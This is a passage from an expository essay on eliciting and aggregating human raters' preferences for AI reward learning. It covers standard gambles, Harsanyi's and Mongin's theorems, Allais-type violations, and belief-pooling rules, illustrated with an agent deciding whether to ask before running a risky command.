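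$$p\,[u(16)-u(9)] = (1-p)\,[u(4)-u(1)] = p\,[u(25)-u(16)].$$

So the step from 9 to 16 minutes is worth as much as the step from 16 to 25. The developer does not need to know $p$, and the rater may distort it, as long as they do so in the same way both times.

We can now use certainty equivalents as the check. Since 16 is halfway between 9 and 25 in utility, a rater who maximises expected utility should find a sure 16 minutes exactly as good as a coin flip between 9 and 25. A rater who would accept a sure 13 minutes in place of the coin flip is either distorting the probabilities or giving certainty extra value.

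For outcomes without a scale, the developer can ask the rater to compare two gambles. One gives a 50 percent chance that the agent asks, and the other gives a chance $q$ that it finishes the task. Otherwise, in both gambles, the files are lost. If asking has a utility of 0.97, the rater should be indifferent when $q$ is 48.5 percent.

### Fitting sure and risky choices together

The last step is to test whether one utility can explain all the rater's choices. Let $a$ be the utility of asking. The developer can use the earlier formula for noisy choices, but with one constant $k$ for sure outcomes and another for lotteries, since people may answer less consistently when they think about odds. The developer fits the data twice, once with the same $a$ for both kinds of choice and once with a separate $a$ for each. If the second fit is better by more than chance would explain, the reward learned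 from sure choices is not the rater's VNM utility.

The rater with the agent would fail this test. Their choices between sure outcomes imply that $a=0.75$, so when the command has a 75 percent chance of success, they should choose asking half the time, however noisy their answers about lotteries are. But they are indifferent only at 97 percent, so they will choose asking far more than half the time.

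If one value of $a$ does fit, the developer has evidence for premise 2 and can keep using the sure comparisons, which are cheaper to collect. The result is a utility for that rater, unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Chen and Liu estimate an investor's utility and noise level together. They require the utility to rise with money, but more slowly as the amount grows. With those constraints, they can write the estimation as a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. They tested the method on a simulated investor. Responses, unlike sums of money, don't fall on a single scale, so a developer would need other assumptions, such as that similar responses have similar utilities, which a neural network could implement.

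### What unlimited data would reveal

Could enough ordinary comparisons make lotteries unnecessary? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what an unlimited amount of each kind of data would reveal about an agent's reward. They describe the agent's behaviour as a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

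| Unlimited choices between | What they determine about the returns |
|---|---|
| Sure trajectories, without noise | Their order |
| Sure trajectories, with logistic noise of known strength | Their values, up to an added constant |
| Lotteries over trajectories, without noise | Their values, up to a positive affine transformation |

If the rater in the agent example chooses between sure outcomes without noise, their choices fit any utility for asking between 0 and 1. They always rank "task done" first and "files lost" last, so their choices don't show how safe a command must be before they would want the agent to run it without asking. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such data can be too ambiguous to identify the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

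Logistic noise appears to reveal even more than lotteries, because it also fixes the unit. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Their theorem assumes that errors follow differences in return, and that the agent should maximise the average of that same return. If the rater's errors follow a scale that puts asking at 0.75, but their attitude to gambles puts it at 0.97, unlimited noisy comparisons will recover 0.75 very precisely.

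The theorem about lotteries assumes that the rater maximises expected return without error. This assumption can also be wrong, but in this case the rater's choices between lotteries can show that it is.

### Gambles over responses, prompts and consequences

A gamble over responses to one prompt matches how a language model samples its answers. The earlier example, a choice between a clumsy answer with the correct dose and a gamble on a polished one, used this kind of gamble. Such choices fix the intervals between responses to that prompt, but they do not show whether an improvement on that prompt matters more than an improvement on another.

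Comparing prompts requires a gamble over which prompt arrives. In the earlier pair of models, one gives the better medical answer and the other gives the better poem. The rater is told the chance that the next request is medical and picks a model. A rater who is indifferent when that chance is 1 percent values the medical improvement 99 times as much as the improvement in the poem, because $0.01\times 99 = 0.99\times 1$. A theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* shows why these questions are necessary. Two rewards represent the same preference between models exactly when one is the other times a single positive constant, plus a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. Gambles within prompts leave a separate multiplier for each prompt, and gambles between prompts reduce these to one.

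Much of the uncertainty about an agent's action is about what will happen after it. A rater who scores "runs the command" is scoring a gamble, and the score depends on the odds the rater had in mind. Suppose running the command scores 3.96 when it succeeds 99 percent of the time. Values of 4 for success and 0 for lost files give that average, and so do values of 5 and −99. If the chance of success falls to 95 percent, the first pair gives 3.8 and the second gives −0.2. If asking first scores 3, the agent should then run the command under the first pair of values but ask under the second.

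Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data determine only the average reward of each action in one environment, they don't constrain the average reward in a new environment wherever the odds have changed. It is therefore safer to ask raters about the outcomes themselves and to state the odds in the question, because otherwise raters will assume their own odds, which will differ.

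Some ordinary responses are also lotteries. Advice to take a medicine, for example, has an uncertain outcome because nobody knows exactly how the medicine will work, so a rater who compares two pieces of such advice is already weighing unstated risks.

### Existing attempts

Health economists have the longest experience with choices between lotteries. They use standard gambles to score states of health, with death at 0 and full health at 1, and governments use these scores to compare treatments. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, a British study of people's views on seizures caused by brain tumours, researchers chose the method partly because it is based on expected utility theory. They also thought that people would find it easier to consider risk than to consider trading away days of life, because seizures are short and intermittent.

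The main alternative to the standard gamble is the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in poor health they would exchange for fewer years in full health. The two methods should give the same values, but the standard gamble usually gives higher ones. In *QALYs without bias*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) had 99 students value three health states with both methods. They also measured how each student treated probabilities and losses. Each standard gamble took four choices, and a session lasted about 55 minutes.

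Other researchers have tried to learn more from each question. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a method in which a computer keeps track of every utility function that fits the answers so far. It finds the sum of money whose utility is least certain and asks the person to choose between that sum and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The odds are set so that either answer halves the range of possible utilities for that sum. If the utility could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best outcome. In numerical tests, the method narrowed the possibilities much faster than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues also prove that it eventually finds the true utility, assuming that the person maximises expected utility and that their utility never changes.

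The closest thing to the coin-flip test for learned rewards used language models as subjects. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a written list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked them to choose one from each pair. They fitted a utility to the choices with a statistical model much like Bradley–Terry, but with Gaussian noise. They then added lotteries as options, fitted a utility to each in the same way, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. If the two agree, the scale that explains the choice frequencies also predicts attitudes to gambles.

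The average gap shrank as models became more capable, both for lotteries with stated odds and for uncertain events, such as an election, where the model had to estimate the odds itself. This is evidence that the two scales can converge, at least in large models. It does not show that they converge in people, but a developer could run the same experiment on raters with few changes.

Other tests on language models gave mixed results. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on the four VNM axioms and found that models which reason before answering satisfy them more often. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, chose almost exactly by expected winnings, but when prompted to feel fear, it almost stopped gambling, even when the odds were good. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility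 nor a leading rival theory describes the risky choices of Gemma-2-9B. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of new choices. However, predicting choices between sure outcomes mostly tests whether the utilities rank the outcomes in the right order.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have offered human raters lotteries over a language model's responses. Whitfill and Slocum left lottery choices to future research when they published their work on money labels in August 2025, and the work since then has used sums of money, simulated investors or the models' own preferences.

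### Cost and hypothetical stakes

One likely reason is the extra time raters would need. Money labels add little time to a plain comparison, whereas a standard gamble takes about six choices for each outcome. With four responses to a prompt, the best and worst can serve as anchors, which leaves two to measure. That makes 12 choices per prompt and about 400,000 for a dataset the size of InstructGPT's, not counting any gambles that compare responses to different prompts.

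A short list of outcomes requires far fewer choices from raters. If an agent's work can end in 20 ways that matter, a rater needs about 108 choices to place the 18 that lie between the best and worst. Developers could therefore start with agents, whose decisions between acting and asking also involve the most risk.

Language models that answer in place of raters can be inconsistent even when the questions involve no gambles. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models that had read a description of what a person wants. They asked the models for the most the person would pay for each of two flights, and separately for the price change that would make the person indifferent between them. If the flights are worth $300 and $220 to the person and have the same price, the second should have to become $80 cheaper. The models'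 answers showed large inconsistencies, which averaging over repeated questions did not remove. The same happened with hotels and apartments.

Stand-ins would also hide differences between people. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) gave the same tests of risk preference to 547 people and 29 models. The models were slightly more cautious than the people and varied less.

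Hypothetical stakes are another difficulty. Respondents in a standard gamble about health don't face the risk of death they accept, and a rater who accepts a 5 percent risk to someone else's files loses nothing if the files are lost. Some gambles over responses are easy to make real. A user can choose between lotteries over answers to their question and then receive the answer that is drawn. For lost files, a developer could tie a bonus payment to the outcome, but that would measure the rater's attitude to losing the bonus rather than the files.

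### How raters depart from expected utility

Even with real stakes, a rater may not have a VNM utility. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* reports that people systematically violate the assumptions behind the standard gamble and have difficulty with probabilities. The best-known violations are the choices that Allais described. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that a large-scale replication by Ruggeri and colleagues confirmed the patterns found by Allais and later by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

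It's harder to predict how often raters will behave this way, because Echenique and Tserenjigmid found far fewer such choices when the gambles were more varied. It's also unclear which axiom the choices break, though Premise 2 fails either way. Most people think they break independence, but the philosopher Isaac Levi held that the person making them has no complete ranking.

The same pattern can change what an agent does. Suppose the rater who is indifferent at 97 percent also answers the question with two gambles. They say that a 50 percent chance that the agent asks is as good as a 44 percent chance that it finishes the task, with files lost otherwise. Given their first answer, expected utility theory predicts 48.5 percent. The second answer implies a utility for asking of 0.44/0.5, or 0.88. When the command has a 95 percent chance of success, the agent should ask according to the first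 answer and go ahead according to the second. Many people give certainty extra value, and asking was certain only in the first question.

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, explains such answers in two ways. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, so a 3 percent risk of losing files feels larger than it is. They also judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. In a standard gamble, the sure outcome is the natural reference point, so losing the files feels like a loss compared with having been able to ask.

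These effects can be stronger for some outcomes than for others. Wakker and Deneffe found that people were more cautious with years of life than with money. But the trade-off method, which cancels out distorted probabilities, produced similarly curved utilities for both. They concluded that the extra caution came from larger departures from expected utility. A developer who uses only standard gambles might therefore overstate how much raters dislike the worst outcomes.

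### Why such preferences do not aggregate

The collective preference can't respect raters as they are, including Allais choices that depart from expected utility, if premise 3 is to hold. Suppose one rater makes such choices and every other rater is indifferent between the lotteries involved. Strong Pareto then requires the collective preference to match that one rater's preference each time, so the collective preference violates independence too.

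Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves a broader result about uncertain events whose odds nobody has stated. Raters may have almost any attitude to such events, including a dislike of unknown odds. They must still satisfy independence when the odds are known, so the theorem does not cover Allais choices with stated probabilities. Zuber also assumes that if one option is at least as good as another however the uncertain event turns out, it is at least as good overall. The collective must meet the same conditions and satisfy strong Pareto, and for each rater there must be a pair of lotteries between which only that rater has a preference. These conditions can all hold only if every rater maximises expected utility and all raters use the same probabilities.

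The earlier example of brevity and sources shows where the conflict comes from. Response *b* satisfies only rater 1, and response *c* satisfies only rater 2. Suppose the collective values *b* and *c* equally. One system gives *b* if some event happens and *c* if it doesn't, and nobody knows how likely the event is. Another system tosses a fair coin to choose between *b* and *c*.

Whether or not the event happens, the first system gives a response that the collective values exactly as much as the coin toss, so the collective must be indifferent between the systems. But rater 1 dislikes unknown odds and prefers the coin toss. Rater 2 treats the event as equally likely to happen or not, and is indifferent. Strong Pareto therefore requires the collective to prefer the coin toss, which contradicts its indifference.

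Zuber considers several ways to avoid this problem. The collective could value outcomes differently depending on which event occurs, which helps when raters disagree about probabilities but not when they depart from expected utility. The theorem could assume weak Pareto instead, but then the collective could follow one person. Or the collective could stop judging options by how they turn out in each event, which makes it hard to keep its decisions consistent over time.

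### Correcting raters' attitudes to risk

A developer could instead correct for the departures. On this view, raters make mistakes about risk as they do about facts, and a system that acts for them should not copy the mistakes. Wakker and Deneffe designed their method for advisers who take this approach. They want a utility that is rational and still represents the client, and they think inconsistent answers should be resolved.

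Lipman and colleagues use a formula for the correction. Suppose a rater is indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble with a chance $p$ of the best outcome, and takes the sure outcome as the reference point. Let $w^+(p)$ be the weight the rater gives to the chance of a gain, $w^-(1-p)$ the weight for the chance of a loss, and $\lambda$ how many times more heavily a loss counts than an equal gain. The gain is $1-u$ and the loss is $u$, so indifference means that $w^+(p)(1-u)=\lambda\,w^-(1-p)\,u$, and hence

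$$u=\frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p)+\lambda\,w^-(1-p)}.$$

If the rater treats probabilities accurately and $\lambda$ is 1, this is $p$. Suppose instead that the rater with the agent treats a 97 percent chance as 84 percent and a 3 percent chance as 8 percent, and counts losses double. The corrected utility of asking is then 0.84/(0.84 + 0.16), or 0.84. The agent would go ahead at a 95 percent chance of success, although the rater said they would rather it asked.

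There is some evidence that such corrections measure something real. In Lipman and colleagues' experiment, the standard gamble and the time trade-off gave significantly different values for all three health states. After a correction for probabilities, losses and attitudes to length of life, the differences were no longer significant. But Lipman and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether people ought to maximise expected utility, and agreement between two methods can't show whether they should.

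Correction also changes which preferences the Pareto condition applies to. If every rater wants the agent to ask at 95 percent, but every corrected utility is higher for going ahead, then their sum is too. The sum satisfies strong Pareto for the preferences the raters would have if they maximised expected utility, but violates it for the preferences they stated.

The developer can at least show the conflict to a rater whose answers imply both 0.97 and 0.88, and ask whether they want to change an answer. If they do, the revised answers are their own and the developer can apply the theorem to them. If they understand the conflict and keep both answers, premise 2 is false for that rater, and a developer who still wants a sum of utilities has to defend overruling them.

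## Handling raters who disagree about facts

Premise 1 of Harsanyi's theorem requires the raters and the collective to use the same probabilities. The gambles in the last section satisfied it because the developer stated the odds. Most comparisons come without stated odds, so each rater assumes their own. Two raters who compare the same pieces of advice can therefore expect different outcomes.

Suppose a town council asks a model whether to build a bypass, and the advice *f* is to build it. The raters disagree about one claim, that a bypass would bring more visitors to the town centre. Rater 1 wants more visitors and thinks the claim is 90 percent likely to be true. Rater 2 wants fewer visitors and thinks the claim is 10 percent likely to be true. Both prefer *f* to doing nothing.

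### States, acts and subjective expected utility

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory of preferences in which the options do not come with probabilities, so people can disagree about them. A state is one way the uncertain facts could turn out, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. If a person's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, person $i$ has a utility $u_i$ for outcomes and a probability $p_i$ for states, and ranks acts by

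$$SEU_i(f)=\sum_s p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s)).$$

Subjective expected utility is expected utility computed with a person's own probabilities. In Savage's theory, the person's preferences between acts determine the probabilities exactly, and the utilities up to a positive affine transformation. A lottery is the special case in which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome.

The bypass example has two states. Doing nothing gives both raters 0.

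| | Utility of *f* if the claim is true | Utility of *f* if the claim is false | Probability that the claim is true | Expected utility of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 90% | 0.6 |
| Rater 2 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Sum | −0.4 | −0.4 | | |

Each rater expects to gain 0.6 from *f*. But a collective that adds the two utilities gets −0.4 whether the claim is true or false. It therefore rejects *f* whatever probability it assigns to the claim, which violates every version of the Pareto condition that covers strict preferences.

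On its own, this case rules out only weights where neither is more than one and a half times the other, since the collective must then reject *f*. With a weight of 2 for rater 1 and 1 for rater 2, *f* is worth 0.4 if the claim is true and −1.6 if it is false, so a collective that thinks the claim 90 percent likely values *f* at 0.2 and accepts it. But the same collective can reject other advice that both raters want. Suppose *g* gives rater 1 a gain of 0.1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, while rater 2 loses 1 if it is true and gains 0.2 if it is false. Rater 1 expects a gain of 0.09 and rater 2 expects 0.08, so both want *g*, but the collective values it at −0.70 and rejects it.

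### Mongin's impossibility theorems

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, proved that the problem does not depend on the numbers. The proof assumes that every rater and the collective maximise subjective expected utility, and that nobody's utility for an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs. The conclusion depends on whether the raters' utilities are affinely independent, as defined earlier, and whether their probabilities are linearly independent, which means that no rater's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'.

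| Version of premise 4 | If the raters' probabilities are independent | If the raters' utilities are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | The collective's utility is one rater's, or the exact opposite of one rater's | The collective's probabilities are one rater's |
| Semistrong or weak Pareto | The collective's utility is one rater's | The collective's probabilities are one rater's |
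| Strong Pareto | Impossible, unless all raters have the same utility | Impossible, unless all raters have the same probabilities |

Two utilities count as the same if they differ only by a positive affine transformation. For the rows below the first, Mongin also assumes that all raters strictly agree about at least one pair of options. When both kinds of independence hold, one rater is a dictator, supplying both the collective's utility and its probabilities. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that with two raters, it is enough for their probabilities to differ and for neither utility to be an affine transformation of the other. The bypass raters meet both conditions.

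*The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* uses a simpler framework, in which an act can give a lottery in each state. Harsanyi's proof then carries over to acts, so Pareto indifference makes the collective's expected utility a weighted sum of the raters' expected utilities, $w_1SEU_1+w_2SEU_2+b$. Now change only what happens if the claim is true. The sum values an outcome $x$ in that state at

$$0.9\,w_1u_1(x)+0.1\,w_2u_2(x),$$

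and in the other state at $0.1\,w_1u_1(x)+0.9\,w_2u_2(x)$. With equal weights, rater 1's utility counts nine times as much as rater 2's if the claim is true, and a ninth as much if it is false. But the collective has only one utility for outcomes, so the ratio has to be the same in both states. That is possible only if $w_1$ or $w_2$ is zero. In general, every rater with a non-zero weight must have the same probabilities as the collective. Strong Pareto requires a positive weight for everyone, so it leaves no room for disagreement about facts.

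Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, had already proved a related result for procedures that derive the group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. If such a procedure adopts any belief that everyone shares and always leads to Pareto-optimal choices, one member must supply all the beliefs. Mongin's theorems concern a single fixed group, so they do not need to assume that beliefs and values are combined separately.

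A developer might reply that the outcomes are the responses themselves. The developer knows how often a model samples each response, so everyone can agree on those odds and Harsanyi's theorem applies to lotteries over responses. The sum of the raters' expected utilities then gives *f* a value of 1.2. This reply is consistent. Mongin notes that the paradox disappears if utilities may depend on the state without restriction, though the collective's preferences then no longer determine its beliefs. Similarly, a sum of rewards for whole responses combines each rater's factual beliefs with their values, and it recommends the bypass based on two predictions that cannot both be right.

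### Whether such agreement should count

Spurious unanimity occurs when people agree on what to choose because their beliefs and their values are both opposed. Mongin (2015, written in 1997) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that such agreement should not bind the collective. In Mongin's example, a bridge could link a poor, traditional country to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to make life a little more convenient and change nothing else.

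On Mongin's view, the collective needs reasons for its ranking and can get them only from the individuals' reasons, which under expected utility are their probabilities and utilities. In the bridge case these reasons conflict, and the Pareto principle has no rule for choosing between them. The collective therefore has no reason to follow the shared preference or to do the opposite.

Such cases are also easy to construct. Take any event that rater 1 thinks more likely than not and rater 2 thinks less likely than not, and any two outcomes that they rank in opposite order. Let one act give rater 1's preferred outcome if the event happens and rater 2's if it does not, and let a second act swap the outcomes. Both raters prefer the first act. In Savage's framework, any difference in the raters' probabilities, however small, guarantees that such an event exists.

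Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, take the case for keeping Pareto more seriously. They imagine a father who can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever of them does better in the next school test. Each child values years of study and thinks they have a one in three chance of winning, so each expects about 2.7 years from the test and prefers the equal split. But adding up the years favours the test, which gives eight years in total whoever wins, while the equal split gives six. To Ceron and Vergopoulos, it seems wrong to overrule the children. They also object that ignoring people's beliefs when judging their welfare is paternalistic.

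The paternalism objection is serious, but the example supports it only weakly. The two children's beliefs conflict, since one of them must win, and no shared probability would make both prefer the split. Much of the split's appeal may come from its equality, which a sum of utilities ignores whatever anyone believes.

Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a compromise in which the collective takes a weighted average of the sum of the raters' own expected utilities and an expected utility that uses the collective's probabilities. If the first term has weight $\gamma$, then *f* is worth $1.2\gamma-0.4(1-\gamma)$, which is positive when $\gamma$ is above one quarter. The developer has to choose $\gamma$. Unless the raters share their probabilities, the compromise satisfies only part of the Pareto condition and part of premise 3 for any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

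A more radical defence of Pareto denies that preferences reveal beliefs at all. Rater 1's preference for *f* depends only on two products, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.1 × −1.2 = −0.12. A probability of 50 percent with utilities of 1.44 and −0.24 gives the same products. If both raters really have probabilities and utilities like these, they agree about the facts, and their utilities sum to +1.2 in both states instead of −0.4. Savage separates the two explanations by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, but choices cannot confirm that assumption. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) describes two reactions. One is to be more cautious about Pareto conditions, since any agreement might be spurious. The other, which the economist Sprumont takes, is to stop talking about beliefs and respect every unanimous choice. The first seems better for a developer, who can ask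 raters what they believe instead of inferring it from their choices.

### Getting raters to agree on the facts

The most direct remedy is to brief raters until their beliefs agree. If both bypass raters think the claim has probability $p$, rater 1 expects $2p-1.2$ from *f* and rater 2 expects $0.8-2p$. Rater 1 wants *f* only if $p$ is above 60 percent, and rater 2 only if it is below 40 percent. They can't both want *f* at the same $p$, so the unanimity disappears, premise 1 holds, and Harsanyi's theorem applies unchanged.

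Exchanging estimates can settle much of a disagreement about facts, even if nobody exchanges evidence. Mongin describes an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 5 balls in 100 are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then estimate the chance that they drew an even number of white balls (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball says 5 percent, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 5 percent and hear each other's answer, each can work out that the other drew a white ball, and both move to 100 percent. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal.

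Raters who start from different probabilities may still disagree after a briefing, and a thorough briefing takes far longer than a comparison. Raters may also agree because they defer to whoever wrote the briefing, in which case the developer has imposed a set of probabilities without saying so.

Raters may not need to agree on an exact probability. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study people who each hold a range of probabilities and rank one act at least as high as another only if it does at least as well at every probability in their range. They report a theorem by Danan and colleagues which implies that the collective can satisfy a Pareto condition and give everyone a positive weight if their ranges all share a probability. For example, if rater 1's range is 50 to 90 percent and rater 2's is 10 to 50 percent, the collective can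 use 50 percent.

Raters who hold a range of probabilities cannot rank many pairs of acts, so they violate completeness. Kurata and Nakamura also show that requiring the collective to withhold a ranking whenever every individual withholds it leads back to dictatorship, even if everyone has the same range. In their example, a reform gives Ann 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Each thinks the first state has a probability of between 20 and 80 percent. Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the probability is 80 percent, and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 20 percent, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good. But their utilities from the reform sum to −40 in both states, so a collective that weights them equally must rank the status quo at least as high.

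### Imposing one set of probabilities

The developer can instead keep each rater's utilities and replace the rater's probabilities. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, and suggests justifying this assumption by giving each person "ideal" preferences, computed with the probabilities of the system that acts for them. Members of the ex post school in welfare economics hold a similar position. They apply the Pareto condition to outcomes and use the social planner's probabilities.

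Replacing the raters' probabilities with the system's own restores the theorem, but for preferences that the raters may not have. In the bypass example, the raters would learn that the system had rejected advice they both wanted. That rejection is justified only if the system's probabilities are better than theirs, and the ex post school does not explain how to obtain good probabilities.

Outcomes are also rarely final. "More visitors in the town centre" is an outcome in the example, but rater 1 may want visitors only because they believe visitors spend money in local shops, and that belief could be wrong too. If disagreement about facts is a reason to set Pareto aside for acts, it is also a reason to set it aside for most of the things we call outcomes, a criticism Mongin finds powerful. A developer who replaces raters' probabilities has to decide which consequences to treat as outcomes,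 and will usually choose the last ones that raters can judge without forecasting much.

### Respecting agreement only where beliefs are shared

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) keep expected utility for the collective but narrow the Pareto condition. In their example, two men consider a duel. Each gets 1 if he wins and −5 if he loses, and each is at least 85 percent sure he will win, so both prefer to fight. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that it must be forbidden.

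A restricted form of Pareto indifference applies only to acts whose outcomes have probabilities on which all raters agree. This condition holds exactly when the collective's utility is a weighted sum of the raters' utilities (plus a constant) and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with belief weights that add up to 1. Combining probabilities this way is called linear pooling. Like Harsanyi's condition, this one does not determine the signs of the weights, but stronger versions do.

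A condition about shared beliefs also governs beliefs that raters do not share. Suppose every rater thinks that some event has a probability of one half. Each is then indifferent between getting *x* if the event happens and *y* if it does not, and getting them the other way round. Under the condition, the collective must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues assume that raters can divide states as finely as they like, and use this to show that the collective's probability for any event depends only on the raters' probabilities for it, and that this dependence preserves mixtures. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, it follows that the collective's probability is a weighted sum of the raters' probabilities.

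The weights on beliefs are separate from the weights on utilities. A developer can give a traffic engineer most of the weight on whether a bypass brings visitors and no extra weight on whether the town should want them. With equal weights on beliefs, the collective probability of the claim is 50 percent, and the collective preference rejects *f* without violating the narrower condition.

That condition ignores some agreement that looks sound. Suppose two raters would each gain 1 from acting on a claim if it is true and lose 1 if it is false. One thinks the claim is 90 percent likely and the other 60 percent. Both want to act on it, but the condition does not apply because their probabilities differ. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a test that covers this case, under which unanimity counts if some belief would justify everyone's preference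 if they all held it. Any probability above 50 percent would do so here, but none would for the bypass.

### Beliefs that must respond to new information

Linear pooling can give the wrong probability when people receive new information. If both people in the urn example draw white balls, each assigns a probability of 5 percent to an even number. Because they agree, the collective probability must also be 5 percent, although their two observations together make an even number certain. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance.

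Dietrich uses a version of the duel to show a second problem. The first man wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The first man gives these three states probabilities of 85, 5 and 10 percent, and the second gives them 15, 15 and 70 percent. This time the second man does not mind losing, so his utilities are 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while the first man's are still 1 and −5. Both men then learn that neither has a better weapon. The group can pool the men's beliefs and then update on this news, or it can pool their beliefs after each man has updated. The table gives the group's expected utility from a duel, with equal weights throughout.

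| Pooling rule | Before the news | After, if the group updates its pooled beliefs | After, if the group pools the updated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.75 | +0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Under linear pooling, whether the group favours the duel depends on whether beliefs are pooled before or after they are updated on new evidence. A system that pools raters' beliefs before deployment and then learns from what it observes could therefore act against the beliefs it would get by asking the same raters again.

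Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. The group's probability for a state $s$ is proportional to

$$p_1(s)^{v_1}\times\dots\times p_n(s)^{v_n},$$

where the belief weights $v_i$ are zero or positive and add up to 1. Dietrich proves that a group must pool beliefs geometrically and utilities linearly if it satisfies three conditions. It updates by Bayes' rule when everyone learns something, small changes in the raters' preferences do not make its own preferences jump, and it satisfies Pareto indifference whenever the raters agree on every probability. (The theorem does not cover cases with exactly two states.) With positive belief weights, the group also responds correctly to what only one member learns. In the urn example, each person rules out every pair of draws that contradicts their own ball. Only two white balls survive both exclusions, so the group becomes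 certain of an even number, as it should.

Under geometric pooling, if one rater with a positive weight gives a state a probability of zero, so does the group, however confident everyone else is. Raters who enter 0 or 100 percent too readily would therefore control the result. Geometric pooling also depends on how the developer divides up the states, so splitting one state into two can change the group's probability for another state. Linear pooling avoids this if the raters' own beliefs stay the same after the split, though Dietrich doubts that they do.

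In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) derive the weighted sum of utilities without determining what the collective should believe. They think one theorem should not settle both questions, because how to combine utilities is a matter of ethics and what to believe is a matter of evidence.

Pivato and Tchouante use events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. Two raters may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but both will give the sixth digit after the decimal point about a one in ten chance of being 7. They will agree even more closely on later digits. Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto condition only to acts that depend on sequences of such events, and only to preferences that hold in the limit. Under mild conditions on beliefs, and if all raters strictly prefer the same lottery in some pair, the collective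 satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the raters' utilities, with no negative weights.

This result probably best fits a developer's needs, because it supports adding utilities without tying the system's factual beliefs to those of its raters. However, it does not protect unanimous preferences about ordinary advice, and the developer has to justify the system's probabilities separately.

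### Letting the weights follow the predictions

The other option is to let each person's weight depend on the state, as the proof of Mongin's theorem implies. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proposes this for a machine that acts for several people. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. Both prefer that the robot give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each then expects 27 instead of the 20 from sharing.

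A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. If Alice's share of the total weight is above two thirds, the robot always gives her the cake. If her share is below one third, the robot always gives the cake to Bob, and in between it splits the cake between them. The colour makes no difference, except that the robot could use it to break ties at the two boundaries. Critch and Russell prove that every policy with fixed weights leaves Alice or Bob with a lower expected utility than the bet does.

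Their rule multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. The robot also uses each person's own beliefs to predict what will serve that person. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 and 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and sharing scores 20. The same factors appeared in the proof for the bypass raters.

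For a model that gives one answer and observes nothing further, the rule reduces to adding the raters' own expected utilities, so it recommends *f*. This gives a reason to add rewards for whole responses, if we are willing to honour bets. For an agent that acts over many steps, fixed weights are not enough, and a rater who predicts badly loses influence over both what the agent values and what it believes.

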